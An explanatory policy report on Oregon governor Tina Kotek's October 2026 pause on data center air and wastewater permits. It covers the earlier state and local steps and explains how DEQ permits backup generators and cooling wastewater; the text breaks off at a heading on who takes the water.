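# Governor Tina Kotek's October 2026 Pause on Data Center Permits in Oregon

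## Oregon's data centers and who approves them

On 9 October 2026, Oregon governor Tina Kotek told Leah Feldon, the director of the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), in a letter to stop issuing the air and water pollution permits that companies need to build or expand data centers. The halt runs until July 2027. Kotek also told the agency to stop processing applications from cities and counties that want to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. These details come from *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) by Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), which got the letter from the governor's office. Most large data centers cannot be built without those permits, so *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*, an article in the trade publication DCD, called the order a de facto moratorium. Kotek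 wrote that she wanted time to consider the recommendations of the seven-member Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, which reported on 2 December, and to allow for new legislation in 2027.

A data center is a building or campus full of servers that store, process and transmit data. Bank records, streamed films and AI models all depend on these servers. A data center also needs transformers, batteries, diesel generators and their fuel tanks, and fans or cooling towers to remove heat. A pollution regulator is involved because of the generators and cooling equipment.

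The largest data centers are called "hyperscale", a term with no fixed size threshold. A hyperscale data center is usually one of several buildings on a campus that a company such as Amazon or Google runs for its own cloud services. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026) uses a classification from the data firm S&P Global, which sorts facilities by how the owner develops and operates them and records size separately. One Amazon complex outside the town of Umatilla draws more than 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 homes, according to *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026). By comparison, a small telecommunications site may need 0.2 megawatts.

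### Where they stand and who owns them

Amazon has the biggest presence. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, began building in Morrow and Umatilla counties about 15 years ago, according to *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026). It now has complexes around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, farming towns near the Columbia River. Google has data centers in The Dalles, farther down the river. Apple and Meta have theirs in Prineville, the seat of Crook County in Central Oregon's high desert.

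In Hillsboro, a suburb west of Portland in Washington County, many of the owners are instead little-known companies (Digital Realty, STACK, Aligned, QTS) that build data centers and rent them out. Jeff Omelchuck, the retired head of an industry association, described the business to the advisory committee. According to his *Data Center Overview* (2026), these companies' biggest customers are the same cloud companies, which rent under private leases and nondisclosure agreements. A Hillsboro building that a cloud company rents in one block can therefore count as "wholesale" rather than hyperscale in the statistics. This may partly explain why Wirkkala and colleagues place every operating hyperscale facility in Oregon in the eastern half of the state.

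It is unclear how much of this serves AI. In February 2026, Omelchuck put the number of dedicated AI data centers in Oregon at zero, with a question mark. Sierra reported that an Amazon manager at a legislative hearing in September would not comment on how many of the company's Oregon sites handle generative AI.

Companies have been building large data centers in Oregon for more than 20 years. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), reprinted from the news site Oregon Capital Chronicle, gives the usual reasons: no sales tax, a moderate climate, relatively cheap electricity and generous property tax incentives. Without a sales tax, companies pay no tax on the purchase when they buy servers or later replace them.

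Climate affects how much power a data center needs. Where the air is cool, an operator can blow it through the server rooms and do without most of the chilling machinery. By Omelchuck's figures, a data center cooled this way uses 5 to 20 percent more power than its computers alone, compared with 30 to 80 percent more with conventional cooling. Cascade Business News' *Data Centers & Central Oregon* attributes Prineville's appeal to its cool, dry air.

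Hillsboro had other attractions for data centers. According to S&P Global (2026), the city's dense electrical network grew to serve Intel's chip plants, which began expanding there around 1980. Omelchuck also lists three trans-Pacific data cables that come ashore in the city.

Property tax abatements, which are temporary exemptions that local governments grant under state programs, have clearly mattered to the companies too. Albertine and Held showed in slides for the advisory committee that data centers held 12 of the 17 abatements then active under Oregon's long-term rural program, which can exempt a project for up to 15 years. Omelchuck's list of what cloud companies look for in a site includes tax breaks and "reliable permitting".

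### How many there are

Published counts of Oregon's data centers range from 39 to 146, and they could all be correct. Several buildings can share one campus and one address, as Ehrlich pointed out, so the total depends on whether one counts campuses or buildings. Some directories list individual rooms. Cleanview's *Data centers in Oregon* (2026), a page from a commercial tracking service, warns that ten "data centers" on such a list may be ten rooms in a single building.

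DEQ counts data centers by campus. In *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, Loyd (2026), a DEQ air quality manager, gave the advisory committee a total of 39 campuses: 16 in Hillsboro, 16 around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, four in the Bend and Prineville area, and three in The Dalles. Axios (2026) reported a Pew Research Center tally that does not consider size.

| Who gives the figure | What one unit is | Statewide count |
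|---|---|---|
| Loyd, for DEQ, July 2026 | A campus with permits | 39 |
| Omelchuck, February 2026 | An entry in an online directory | 123 |
| Axios, from Pew, April 2026 | A data center of any size | 115 operating, 27 planned |
| Wirkkala and colleagues, September 2026 | A facility in S&P Global's database | 111 operating, 32 planned or under construction |
| Cleanview, November 2026 | A building | 100 operating, 46 planned or under construction, on 44 campuses |

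Most news readers will have seen a figure of about 125 data centers. VanderHart (2026), in *As Oregon cities buck data centers*, wrote of "roughly 125 facilities", and KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) gives "more than 120". Neither article gives a source, but both figures are close to the directory's 123. That total is imprecise, since Omelchuck's breakdown of it (about 61 hyperscale sites, 42 belonging to data center companies and 10 for telecommunications) adds up to 113. The last three rows of the table all add up to between 142 and 146, but the agreement is partly luck, since Cleanview counts buildings and leaves out many of the small sites that directories include.

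Counts of data centers in Morrow and Umatilla counties differ largely because some count complexes and others count buildings. Sierra reported more than 50 data centers in the two counties. Ehrlich counted about 45 hyperscale buildings in the Lower Umatilla Basin, the area around the three Amazon towns, and also wrote that Amazon has 14 data centers there. Those 14 are complexes; the one outside Umatilla has four buildings. After the October letter, OPB wrote of "more than a dozen hyperscale data centers" and linked to the count of 14. At about three buildings per complex, the 14 complexes and roughly 45 buildings are much the same facilities, and Sierra's figure would fit a count of buildings that includes some smaller or newer ones. Counts for Prineville differ in the same way. Cascade Business News reports two hyperscale data centers there, and Ehrlich about 13 hyperscale buildings.

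DEQ's campus count is probably the most useful one for judging the permit pause, because the agency issues the permits. But every count, including DEQ's, is a poor guide to the size of the industry. Pew ranked Oregon ninth among the states by number of data centers, but Omelchuck put Oregon, or the Pacific Northwest as a whole, second or third among American markets by electrical load.

Wirkkala and colleagues measured about 22.1 million square feet of operating data centers in Oregon, more than 92 percent of it in Washington, Morrow, Umatilla and Crook counties. The eastern half of the state has 70 of the 111 operating facilities and 15.7 million of those square feet. But of the 32 facilities that companies have planned or begun, 23 are in the west, mostly in Washington County, and 19 are wholesale buildings for rent. The pause therefore affects both Amazon and the companies that rent out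 data centers in Hillsboro.

### The ECOnorthwest study

Much of what is known about the industry as a whole comes from that September 2026 study by Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira. Terry Wirkkala and Natalie Walker work at ECOnorthwest, an economics consultancy with its main Oregon office in Portland, and João Ferreira works at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center. The Lemelson Foundation, a private philanthropy, funded the study. The researchers said they aimed to give policymakers a common set of facts, and they took no position on whether data centers are good or bad for Oregon.

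The team presented early results to the advisory committee on 31 July in *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala and Ferreira, 2026), a set of slides that also explains the methods. The list of facilities comes from S&P Global's 451 Research database. To estimate electricity use, the team started with the computing power installed at each facility and adjusted it for the share the operator uses and for cooling and other overhead. They then converted the result to annual consumption, without assuming that every site runs at full capacity.

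The jobs figure comes from 2024 payroll records that employers file with the state, and was checked against other methods. It includes only the people who operate the sites and excludes contractors, construction crews and corporate staff. Property tax figures come from county records.

The researchers used IMPLAN, a standard input-output model, to trace effects on the wider economy. The model adds up the money that data centers spend, the resulting activity among their suppliers (the "indirect" effect) and the household spending that comes from wages (the "induced" effect). It does not estimate what the same land, power and workers would have produced without the data centers, so its totals are not the amount Oregon would lose if the industry left.

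The researchers also write that they have not independently verified all of their information, and the industry is secretive. Omelchuck described companies that make deals through shell companies and require utilities to keep their power and water use confidential. Wirkkala and Ferreira conceded that information is scarce on cooling technology and site design, which largely determine water use. The study is still the most complete account available, but its figures for buildings and payroll jobs deserve more confidence than its figures for water.

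### Who has to say yes

No single office approves a data center in Oregon. A company that wants to build one needs agreement from most or all of the following:

- The city or county, which decides whether the land may hold a data center. Hillsboro allows them in its industrial areas with some limitations, according to Dias (2026), in *Data Centers and Hillsboro*, though in late July 2026 the city council blocked new ones for 120 days. David Sykes, who chairs Morrow County's board of commissioners, told Sierra that decisions about private land should be left to the counties.
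- The electric utility, which has to have enough power and enough wire. S&P Global found that some Hillsboro projects have struggled to secure the electricity they would need at full size.
- The water supplier, usually a city. Wirkkala and Ferreira expected most of the water that data centers use directly to come through municipal systems and not from the companies' own wells. In Hermiston, Ehrlich reported, Amazon put about $25 million toward water and other utility works so that the city could supply it.
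- DEQ, which issues an air permit, mainly for the backup generators, and permits for the disposal of used cooling water, often to the city or port that takes it. The agency's staff also review projects for their effect on groundwater, as Kucinski (2026), in *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers*, told the committee.
- Any state agency whose property the project would use or cross. In *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, the Oregon Governor's Office lists easements, rights-of-way, leases and sales among the requests at stake. Many projects need none of these. Morrow County's planner told Sierra she did not think any of the data centers in the pipeline there involved state land.

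Local officials leave air pollution almost entirely to the state. "We're not air quality experts," Hermiston's assistant city manager, Mark Morgan, told Ehrlich. Data centers are a small part of DEQ's work. Oregon DEQ (2025) told legislators that it has around 2,500 smaller air polluters and about 100 major ones under permit.

DEQ issues pollution permits, inspects the sites and penalizes violations. The Environmental Quality Commission, a citizen board, oversees DEQ and adopts its rules. DEQ's director, Feldon, reports to the commission and briefed its members in January on senior staff changes (Feldon, 2026, *Director's Report*). Kotek addressed the October letter to Feldon.

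The governor heads the executive branch and can direct its agencies, propose bills, and sign or veto what the Legislature passes. The Legislature writes the laws and sets taxes. In 2026 it excluded new data centers from the tax breaks in Oregon's standard enterprise zones. That exclusion ends 90 days after the 2027 session adjourns, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The Corvallis Advocate reported that Kotek has repeatedly insisted she has no power to order a statewide moratorium without the Legislature, which next meets in January 2027.

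## The steps before the permit pause, January to September 2026

Kotek maintained that she could not ban data centers herself, so between January and September she used the powers she already had. She appointed a committee, signed a tax bill, cancelled a land sale, encouraged cities to pass their own moratoriums and finally closed state property to the industry. Throughout this period, a company with private land and a willing city or county could still build.

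### The advisory committee

Kotek announced the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee on 20 January 2026. A press release from the Oregon Governor's Office, *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*, lists its seven members. One co-chair, Margaret Hoffmann, represents Oregon on the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a four-state body that plans the region's electricity supply. The other, Michael Jung, works on energy and climate policy. The remaining members are Dan Dorran, who chairs the Umatilla County commission; Greg Dotson of the University of Oregon; Bill Edmonds of the University of Portland; Tim Miller, the director of Oregon Business for Climate; and Jean Wilson of the investment firm Sandbrook Capital. The release lists no member as affiliated with a data center company or an electric utility. Dorran is the only local elected official, and his county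 is one of the two where Amazon has its biggest presence.

The State of Oregon's *Oregon Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* (2026), dated 27 January, sets out the committee's charge. Kotek wanted recommendations for a "comprehensive regulatory framework". The members were to review other states' rules, find out what was driving development in Oregon, gather information on jobs, energy, water and land use, and hold one public meeting a month for six months.

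The committee could only advise, and its charge assumed that more data centers would come. The goal was to help Oregon take "strategic advantage" of the economic opportunity while keeping utility costs and environmental impacts sustainable. One line mentions a need for siting criteria "before further development occurs", which could be read as an argument for waiting, but neither the charge nor the press release proposed a halt.

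The committee also ran late. Its members first met on 27 February, according to OPB's *Hillsboro will not get more industrial land for high tech, data centers* (2026), and their report was due by October. By September the Oregon Governor's Office was promising the report "by the end of the year", and it came out on 2 December. Kotek repeatedly gave the committee's unfinished work as a reason to hold off on new data centers. On the original schedule, she would have had the report at about the time she ordered the permit pause.

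Meanwhile the Legislature had passed House Bill 4084, which excludes new data centers from enterprise zone tax breaks. KLCC reported that Kotek initially opposed the exclusion, but she signed the bill, and it took effect on 5 June. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, its supporters, too, said it would give the committee time to work. The bill makes new data centers more expensive but doesn't forbid them. *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026) reported that companies kept submitting development applications to local governments.

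### The Salem land sale

On 30 July Kotek told the Department of Administrative Services to terminate a contract to sell state land to Verrus, a California developer. The land was about 32 acres at the Mill Creek Corporate Center in southeast Salem, the state capital. According to the Oregon Governor's Office press release, *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center*, she did so "upon learning of the proposed development". That wording suggests that one of her agencies had agreed to the sale before she knew what Verrus planned to build.

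Many residents were just as surprised. Dake's *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (2026) reports that they had learned only that week of plans for a $5 billion data center and objected at a city council meeting. Councilors voted that night to look into banning nondisclosure agreements with data center companies, according to Salem Reporter's *Salem council votes to explore banning NDAs with data center companies* (2026).

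On the day of Kotek's announcement, Dake wrote that it was unclear whether the governor could stop the project or had even fully cancelled the land sale. The state's parcel was less than half of the site. *Oregon Governor Halts Data Center Project And Blocks Land Sale Approval* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Verrus had planned three buildings on 75 acres and expected to close the purchase in October.

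Within days of the cancellation, a company called Alderstone applied to the city on Verrus's behalf for a campus of two one-story buildings with a combined footprint of 600,000 square feet. w.media's *Verrus data center filing sidesteps land-sale block and looming moratorium* (2026) reported the application on 3 August, the week the council was due to discuss a moratorium. The cancellation did not prevent the application because the state, as a landowner, could refuse to sell its own 32 acres but had no say over the rest of the site.

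Verrus also says it uses batteries for backup power, while many Oregon data centers rely on diesel generators (OPB, 2026). If the Salem campus uses batteries, it may have little need for the air permits that Kotek later told DEQ to withhold.

### Local moratoriums

The week after she ended the land deal, Kotek announced that she supported "locally-set moratoriums" on new data centers until she could review the committee's findings and the Legislature could consider a new law. *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, her office's press release, says the state "lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium". Whether that is correct is a separate legal question. Her support made it politically easier for local governments to adopt moratoriums but gave them no new powers.

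Cities and counties could already impose moratoriums, under fairly strict conditions. If a city or county is not short of roads, water or other key facilities, it must demonstrate a "compelling need", according to the statute quoted in a decision by the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals (1990), the state tribunal that reviews local land use decisions. This kind of moratorium can initially last up to 120 days. To extend it, the local government must hold a public hearing and adopt written findings that the problem still exists and that it is making reasonable progress on it, according to Justia's *2015 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2015). Each extension can last up to six months.

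Local governments have lost cases on the compelling need test. The Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals' *Moratoria* summarizes a case in which a county failed the test because, by its own account, zoning rules could deal with the harms it feared. The county's wish to avoid amending its zoning rules twice did not justify delaying development.

#### Hillsboro

Hillsboro's council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium on 27 July, three days before Kotek cancelled the Salem sale. Mayor Beach Pace said the city gave only one day's notice of the meeting to keep companies from rushing in applications, Bartholomew reported. The moratorium covers new and expanded data centers as well as battery storage sites, over the objections of the local electric utility and renewable energy advocates.

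Hillsboro's moratorium applies only where the data center or battery facility is a "primary use" of the site. The City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) defines that as more than 20 percent of the floor area or original construction value, or more than 20 percent or 20 megawatts of the electrical capacity. A factory with a modest server room should therefore be exempt. Projects whose developers applied before the vote are also exempt. The city said there were at least seven such sites, already under construction or moving through permitting, Bartholomew reported.

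Most of the residents who testified were in favor. The Washington County Chamber of Commerce, another business group and three unions were against. The chamber argued that the city should wait until the governor's advisory committee had finished its work. Kotek, by contrast, saw the unfinished study as a reason to stop building in the meantime.

The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) states that the legal findings behind the moratorium "do not conclude" that data centers harm the city's environment or economy. In the city's view, the findings identify enough questions to justify time for study. That candor could weaken the city's position if a developer appealed, since unanswered questions may not amount to a compelling need.

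Hillsboro planned to decide first where to allow data centers and then, in winter and spring 2027, to write standards for their design. It wanted to have local studies before adopting the rules so that the rules could "withstand legal challenges", according to its project page, *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro*. The city moved staff from other work to keep to this schedule, and it warned that changes to its housing code might take longer.

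The first 120 days ended on 24 November. Bartholomew reported that the council could add another 120 days, but the city and the statute both set the limit on an extension at six months. Councilors were to vote on an extension on 17 November, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). A full six-month extension would run to late May 2027, about five weeks before Kotek's own pauses end.

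#### Hood River, Salem and Woodburn

Hood River, a small city in the Columbia River Gorge, approved a moratorium three months before Hillsboro did, although several news reports called Hillsboro's the first in Oregon. Hood River's council voted unanimously on 27 April for a moratorium lasting until 31 December, Columbia Gorge News reported. Councilor Doug Stepina had asked for it because the city's development code had no rules for data centers and was being revised.

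The oversight is understandable, since Hood River has no commercial or industrial parcel big enough for a standard data center, which needs roughly 40 acres, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*. Councilor Anna Cavaleri called a moratorium "a solution looking for a problem" but voted to have the resolution drafted. The council renewed the moratorium in November. Trisha Walker described it as "largely symbolic" in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*.

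Hood River's first moratorium was to last about eight months, twice the statute's initial limit for a moratorium based on compelling need. It is unclear how the city justified the longer period under the law. Developers had nowhere to build there anyway, so they would have had little reason to challenge it.

Salem's council voted unanimously in August to begin adopting a moratorium, and the city had a temporary ban in place by mid-September. If Salem exempts earlier applications, as Hillsboro does, the ban will not apply to the Verrus project, which prompted it.

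Woodburn, between Salem and Portland, followed on 14 September, when its council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium expiring in mid-January 2027. The city had no applications pending, but officials had said that Verrus was exploring a site there. The company told reporters that it had looked at Woodburn but had no near-term plans. OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reports city manager Scott Derickson's concern that a single project could need more water than the city can supply. Some residents wanted a permanent ban, but councilor Mark Wilk was not sure the city could impose one.

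The Amazon, Google, Apple and Meta campuses in eastern and central Oregon are all outside these four cities. KLCC noted that local governments in rural Oregon are often less resistant to data centers. Support for local moratoriums could therefore do little in the counties with most of the state's hyperscale buildings, because leaders there were not asking for a pause.

### The state-land pause

On 8 September Kotek, who was running for reelection, spoke at a rally against data centers outside the Capitol in Salem. She said for the first time that she wanted the Legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027. Until then she had said she would wait for the committee before deciding what to ask of lawmakers. She also announced that she was closing state property to new data center projects. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she told the crowd, KLCC reported.

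The state-land pause covers requests that agencies had not yet approved. According to the Oregon Governor's Office, it stops:

- easements and rights-of-way, which let a company run a pipe, cable or road across land it does not own;
- leases and rentals;
- land-use permits;
- sales and other transfers of state-owned property.

The pause lasts through 1 July 2027, unless the governor or the Legislature takes other statewide action first. Companies keep the approvals they already had, and it does not apply to projects that need nothing from state land.

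Kotek's chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, passed the instruction on to agency heads in a letter the same day. Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026) quotes from it. The letter told any agency with pending discussions or requests involving "data center-related easements" or a possible sale or transfer of state property to stop work immediately and send Bogue a status report by 14 September. Agencies also had to report "any uncertainty" about whether their work was connected to data centers. A spokesman for Kotek told the newspaper that the reports would help her determine how many proposals the pause affected.

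The pause appears to have been a less formal instruction than an executive order, though some news reports call it one. The Governor's Office describes it as a "directive" and cites no order number, which a formal executive order in Oregon would carry, and the chief of staff instructed the agencies by letter. Two versions of one Oregon Capital Chronicle article use different terms. OPB's *Fiber, broadband projects by Oregon highways on hold* (2026) has "executive order", while The Corvallis Advocate's *After Kotek Data Center Moratorium, ODOT Puts a Hold on Broadband* (2026) has "directive". The difference seems to have mattered little to the agencies, which answer to the governor either way.

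### The highway fiber permits

The Oregon Department of Transportation owns the land beside state highways, where telecommunications companies usually bury their fiber-optic cables. A company needs a right-of-way permit to dig there. After Kotek's directive, the department put at least 20 of these permit applications on hold, according to records it released to the Capital Chronicle.

| Company | Applications on hold | Where the cables would go |
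|---|---|---|
| Zayo | 9 | Between Morrow and Multnomah counties, and between Wheeler and Clackamas counties |
| Lumen | 9 | Wasco, Umatilla, Baker, Lincoln, Linn and Malheur counties |
| Intermountain Infrastructure Group | 2 | Into Umatilla County |

None of these was an application to build a data center. Kevin Glenn, a spokesman for the department, said the companies wanted to bury a large amount of conduit, which "strongly indicated a potential connection to data centers". The department knew little about what the cables were for, so it asked the companies to describe their projects.

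The suspicion was reasonable, because Zayo finished a 622-mile cable route in 2025 that links data centers in Umatilla and Prineville to Reno, Nevada, and Lumen owns six data centers in Oregon. But all three companies' networks also connect cellular providers and other customers. A cable along a highway can serve both a data center and a cell tower, and neither the governor's announcement nor the quoted parts of Bogue's letter explains how to treat such a project.

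The wording of the instructions probably made the problem worse. Kotek's announcement referred to requests "for data center projects", which most people would take to mean the data centers themselves, but Bogue used the broader phrase "data center-related". Bogue asked agencies to report the cases they were unsure about. The letter as quoted does not tell them to stop work on those cases, but the transportation department did so anyway. After receiving such a letter from the governor's office, the department must have thought it safer to hold a permit than to issue one.

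The Data Center Coalition, which represents technology companies, objected that the state was stopping work "midstream" on projects that had followed the rules. Khara Boender, its West Coast director of government affairs, said this would worry companies considering long-term investment in Oregon. The three fiber companies did not respond to the Capital Chronicle's requests for comment over two weeks, so the cost of the delay to them is unclear. Intermountain had been aiming to finish its Pacific Northwest route in 2026.

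All 20 applications were apparently still on hold on 2 November, when *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (D'Attaray, 2026) covered them in a trade publication. The department had set no deadline for the companies to answer its questions, and Glenn said the timing was up to them.

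## Getting an air or wastewater permit for a data center

Nearly all large data centers need an air permit because they keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. Few need a highway easement or state land. In a blackout, batteries power the servers for about ten minutes, Ehrlich reported. Then dozens or even hundreds of generators, each the size of a train car, take over. A company could in principle build without backup power, but its customers pay for servers that keep running during an outage.

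By July 2026 Oregon's 39 permitted campuses had 2,482 large generators with a combined capacity of 6,328 megawatts, according to Loyd. That is an average of 64 per campus, at about 2.5 megawatts each. In 2012 the combined capacity was 135 megawatts.

### How operators may run the generators

Operators run each generator for about 30 minutes every two weeks to check that it works, and once a year they test it under load. The short runs add up to about 13 hours a year, close to the 12 hours Amazon gives for its own generators.

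Federal rules set no time limit on running a generator in an emergency, but they cap all other use at 100 hours per generator per calendar year. Most of that is meant for maintenance and testing, but up to 50 hours may go to other uses, including "dispatch", which means running the generators to help the local grid. Oregon DEQ's *Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit* (2025), a template for new data center permits, reproduces the federal conditions for dispatch. The local grid operator must order the dispatch to prevent a voltage collapse or overloaded lines, and the power must stay in the data center or support the local network. A company may not use those hours to lower its electricity bill at times of peak demand.

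Most Oregon permits are stricter than the federal rules. Loyd told the advisory committee that the state's permits generally allow fewer than 100 hours and that most data centers have no permission for dispatch.

### Potential to emit

Regulators classify a facility by its potential to emit, the most pollution it could release in a year under its permit limits. Its actual emissions may be far lower. A facility that could emit 100 tons a year of a common pollutant such as nitrogen oxides is a "major source" and needs a more demanding federal permit, known as Title V. Oregon's major sources include paper mills and power plants.

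A large data center would easily pass 100 tons if it ran all its generators year-round, so the company accepts binding limits on hours or fuel that keep its potential to emit below that threshold. A source that qualifies as minor because of such permit limits is called a "synthetic minor" source. Loyd's slides put Oregon's data centers in this category and list no major sources among them. Amazon Data Services uses the term for PDX109, a data center in Boardman that is permitted to have 112 emergency generators.

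DEQ's template sets two limits on nitrogen oxide emissions over any 12 consecutive months. Testing and other non-emergency operation may emit no more than 39 tons, or less if the site's potential emissions are lower. Total emissions, including those from emergency operation, may not exceed 99 tons.

The second limit keeps data centers out of the major-source category, but it probably would not restrain them in a long blackout, when they would pollute most. Ali Mirzakhalili, DEQ's air quality administrator, told Ehrlich that Amazon would probably burn more fuel than its permits allow in such a blackout, and said "we're not going to stop that."

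### A worked example

Amazon's PDX-4 in Boardman has been running since 2013 and has 98 generators, according to *Amazon Data Services*, Oregon DEQ's page on the site's toxics review. Calculating the site's potential to emit also requires each generator's hourly nitrogen oxide emissions.

The news article *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (Ehrlich, 2026) estimates that generators would emit about 9 tons an hour during a blackout at all 14 Amazon campuses in the Lower Umatilla Basin. Those campuses have about 3,700 megawatts of generators, so each megawatt would emit roughly 5 pounds an hour, and a generator of average size in Oregon would emit about 12. The true rate for PDX-4 could well be higher, because Ehrlich used the low end of the experts' range and left generators with pollution controls out of the emissions total, though perhaps not out of the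 3,700 megawatts.

The sum is then 98 generators × 12 pounds × hours of running, divided by 2,000 to convert pounds to tons.

| Hours per generator in a year | Nitrogen oxides from PDX-4 |
|---|---|
| 12 (routine testing) | 7 tons |
| 100 (federal non-emergency cap) | 59 tons |
| 170 (about a week of blackout) | 100 tons |
| 8,760 (all year) | 5,150 tons |

The federal cap on hours keeps PDX-4 below the 100-ton threshold, which it could exceed fiftyfold if its hours were unlimited. This result depends heavily on how much the generators emit per hour. If each released a little over 20 pounds an hour, together they would reach 100 tons in 100 hours.

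Permits therefore often limit fuel as well. A letter from Oregon DEQ (2025) gives PDX-4's annual limit as 269,504 gallons, or 2,750 gallons per generator. Under the template, operators must calculate their emissions every month by multiplying the fuel they burned by an emission factor for each type of engine.

Outsiders cannot do the same for Google's data centers in The Dalles. Google asked DEQ to treat its list of generators as a trade secret, and the agency agreed, Ehrlich reported.

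### From application to decision

A large data center needs a Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit. Oregon DEQ told legislators in November 2025 that, for a minor source, this permit serves as both the construction and operating permit. The company therefore needs it before it builds.

To apply, the company describes its generators and submits an inventory of their emissions. DEQ also needs a finding from the city or county that the project is compatible with local land use rules, so a local refusal can stop the process before the state decides.

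**Modeling.** A data center with low annual emissions can pollute the air badly for an hour if it tests many generators at once. Since 2021 DEQ has required new and modified data centers to show that they meet federal short-term air quality standards. Modelers simulate how the exhaust would spread from the site. This is hard because each engine runs for less than 100 hours a year, at irregular times, as Kristen Martin of DEQ explained in a 2023 talk, *Data Centers in Oregon*. Modelers therefore use a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen testing times. They model only testing and maintenance because Oregon does not regulate emergency running. Ehrlich found that the permits also don't account for several neighboring data centers running their generators at the same time.

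**Toxics review.** New facilities also have to go through Cleaner Air Oregon, a state program that began in 2018 and regulates toxic air pollutants based on the health risk to people nearby. The company lists its toxic emissions, proposes a method for modeling them, and calculates the risk at nearby homes, schools and workplaces. DEQ has to approve each stage before it can accept the next.

At PDX-4, the review took almost 18 months, from 27 June 2024, when DEQ called the site into the program, to 17 December 2025, when it approved the risk assessment. The agency sent back the emissions inventory twice and the modeling plan once. Some of its comments were about consistency, such as generators with different names in different tables. Others could have changed the results. For example, DEQ asked why Amazon had ignored a neighboring plant's buildings, which could affect how the exhaust moves.

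The dates on DEQ's page suggest the agency was not the main cause of the delay. DEQ spent about 343 of the 538 days waiting for Amazon and about 195 reviewing Amazon's documents. Amazon's longest wait for DEQ was 93 days, for comments on the modeling plan. The fees were small for a company of Amazon's size: $10,000 to enter the program, according to Oregon DEQ (2024), and $11,831 for the risk assessment, according to DeVita-McBride (2025), the engineer who handled the case.

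PDX-4 was an existing data center and could keep operating during the review. A new data center has to finish the review before it gets its air permit. Amazon had to finish one for PDX194, near Hermiston, according to the Hermiston Herald's *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center* (2024).

**Drafting and public notice.** DEQ turns the results into permit conditions, which can include daily and annual fuel limits, permitted hours for testing, and exhaust measurements every five years. It then publishes the draft permit for comment. For PDX194, DEQ had concluded by this stage that the emissions met its health standards without extra pollution controls.

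**Hearing and decision.** Residents can ask DEQ for a public hearing. In Boardman, where Amazon wants to build another hyperscale data center, 700 people signed a petition for a hearing, according to the campaign group Oregon Rural Action. The group says the final decision on that permit is up to DEQ's director, Leah Feldon, the Corvallis Advocate reported.

The company can build once DEQ has issued the permit. Whether it can do work such as clearing land or pouring foundations before then depends on what counts as construction. The federal Environmental Protection Agency has listed a proposed rule that would redefine "begin actual construction" in its New Source Review program. The change may have little effect in Oregon, since Martin said that most data centers there do not trigger the state's version of that program.

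#### A shorter route for cleaner generators

Since 2025, DEQ has offered a faster process to companies that fit their generators with pollution controls. Most data centers in Oregon use "Tier 2" engines, which meet a federal emission standard but have no such controls. According to Oregon DEQ's *Data Center Permit*, a company can add a particulate filter and catalysts to cut a Tier 2 engine's emissions to the much lower level of Tier 4, the cleanest class. A company that does this can skip the site-specific modeling and use a DEQ tool to estimate the toxic risk.

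The filter works immediately, but the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides takes 15 to 20 minutes to warm up. In a half-hour test, it is fully working for half the time or less. To allow for this, DEQ limits emissions from regular testing to 50 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour for the whole site. If each generator released 12 pounds an hour, a half-hour test would produce 6 pounds, and the operator could test eight generators an hour.

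By the end of July 2026, DEQ had issued no permits this way, although Loyd said interest was growing. Cost may be one reason for the lack of permits. Ehrlich said a generator with pollution controls costs more than $1 million, almost twice as much as a standard one.

#### Changing a permitted data center

An air permit covers specific generators in specific locations, so a company often has to go back to DEQ when its plans change. The permit for Amazon's PDX130 in Umatilla requires a new risk assessment if the company wants to alter a physical feature of the site that affected the first assessment. Trinity Consultants (2024) wrote to DEQ on Amazon's behalf about a change in generator locations there. Martin described such modifications as frequent. An expansion that adds generators needs DEQ's approval even if the original buildings were permitted years ago.

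### Why cooling produces wastewater

*Session 2* (2026), the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's summary of its March meeting, reports that sustainability consultant Josh Hatch compared data centers to big toasters that need cooling. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, which works especially well in the dry air of eastern Oregon. The evaporated water leaves behind salts and minerals, which build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain some of it, known as "blowdown", and add fresh water.

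The drained water is also warm and may contain chemicals that prevent corrosion, mineral deposits and microbial growth. According to *Data Centers and Water* (Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026), many of these chemicals may be harmless to people or wildlife but still disrupt a sewage plant. Smaller plants rely on bacteria to break down pollutants. If the incoming water kills those bacteria or washes them out, the plant can take several weeks to recover.

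#### Who takes the water

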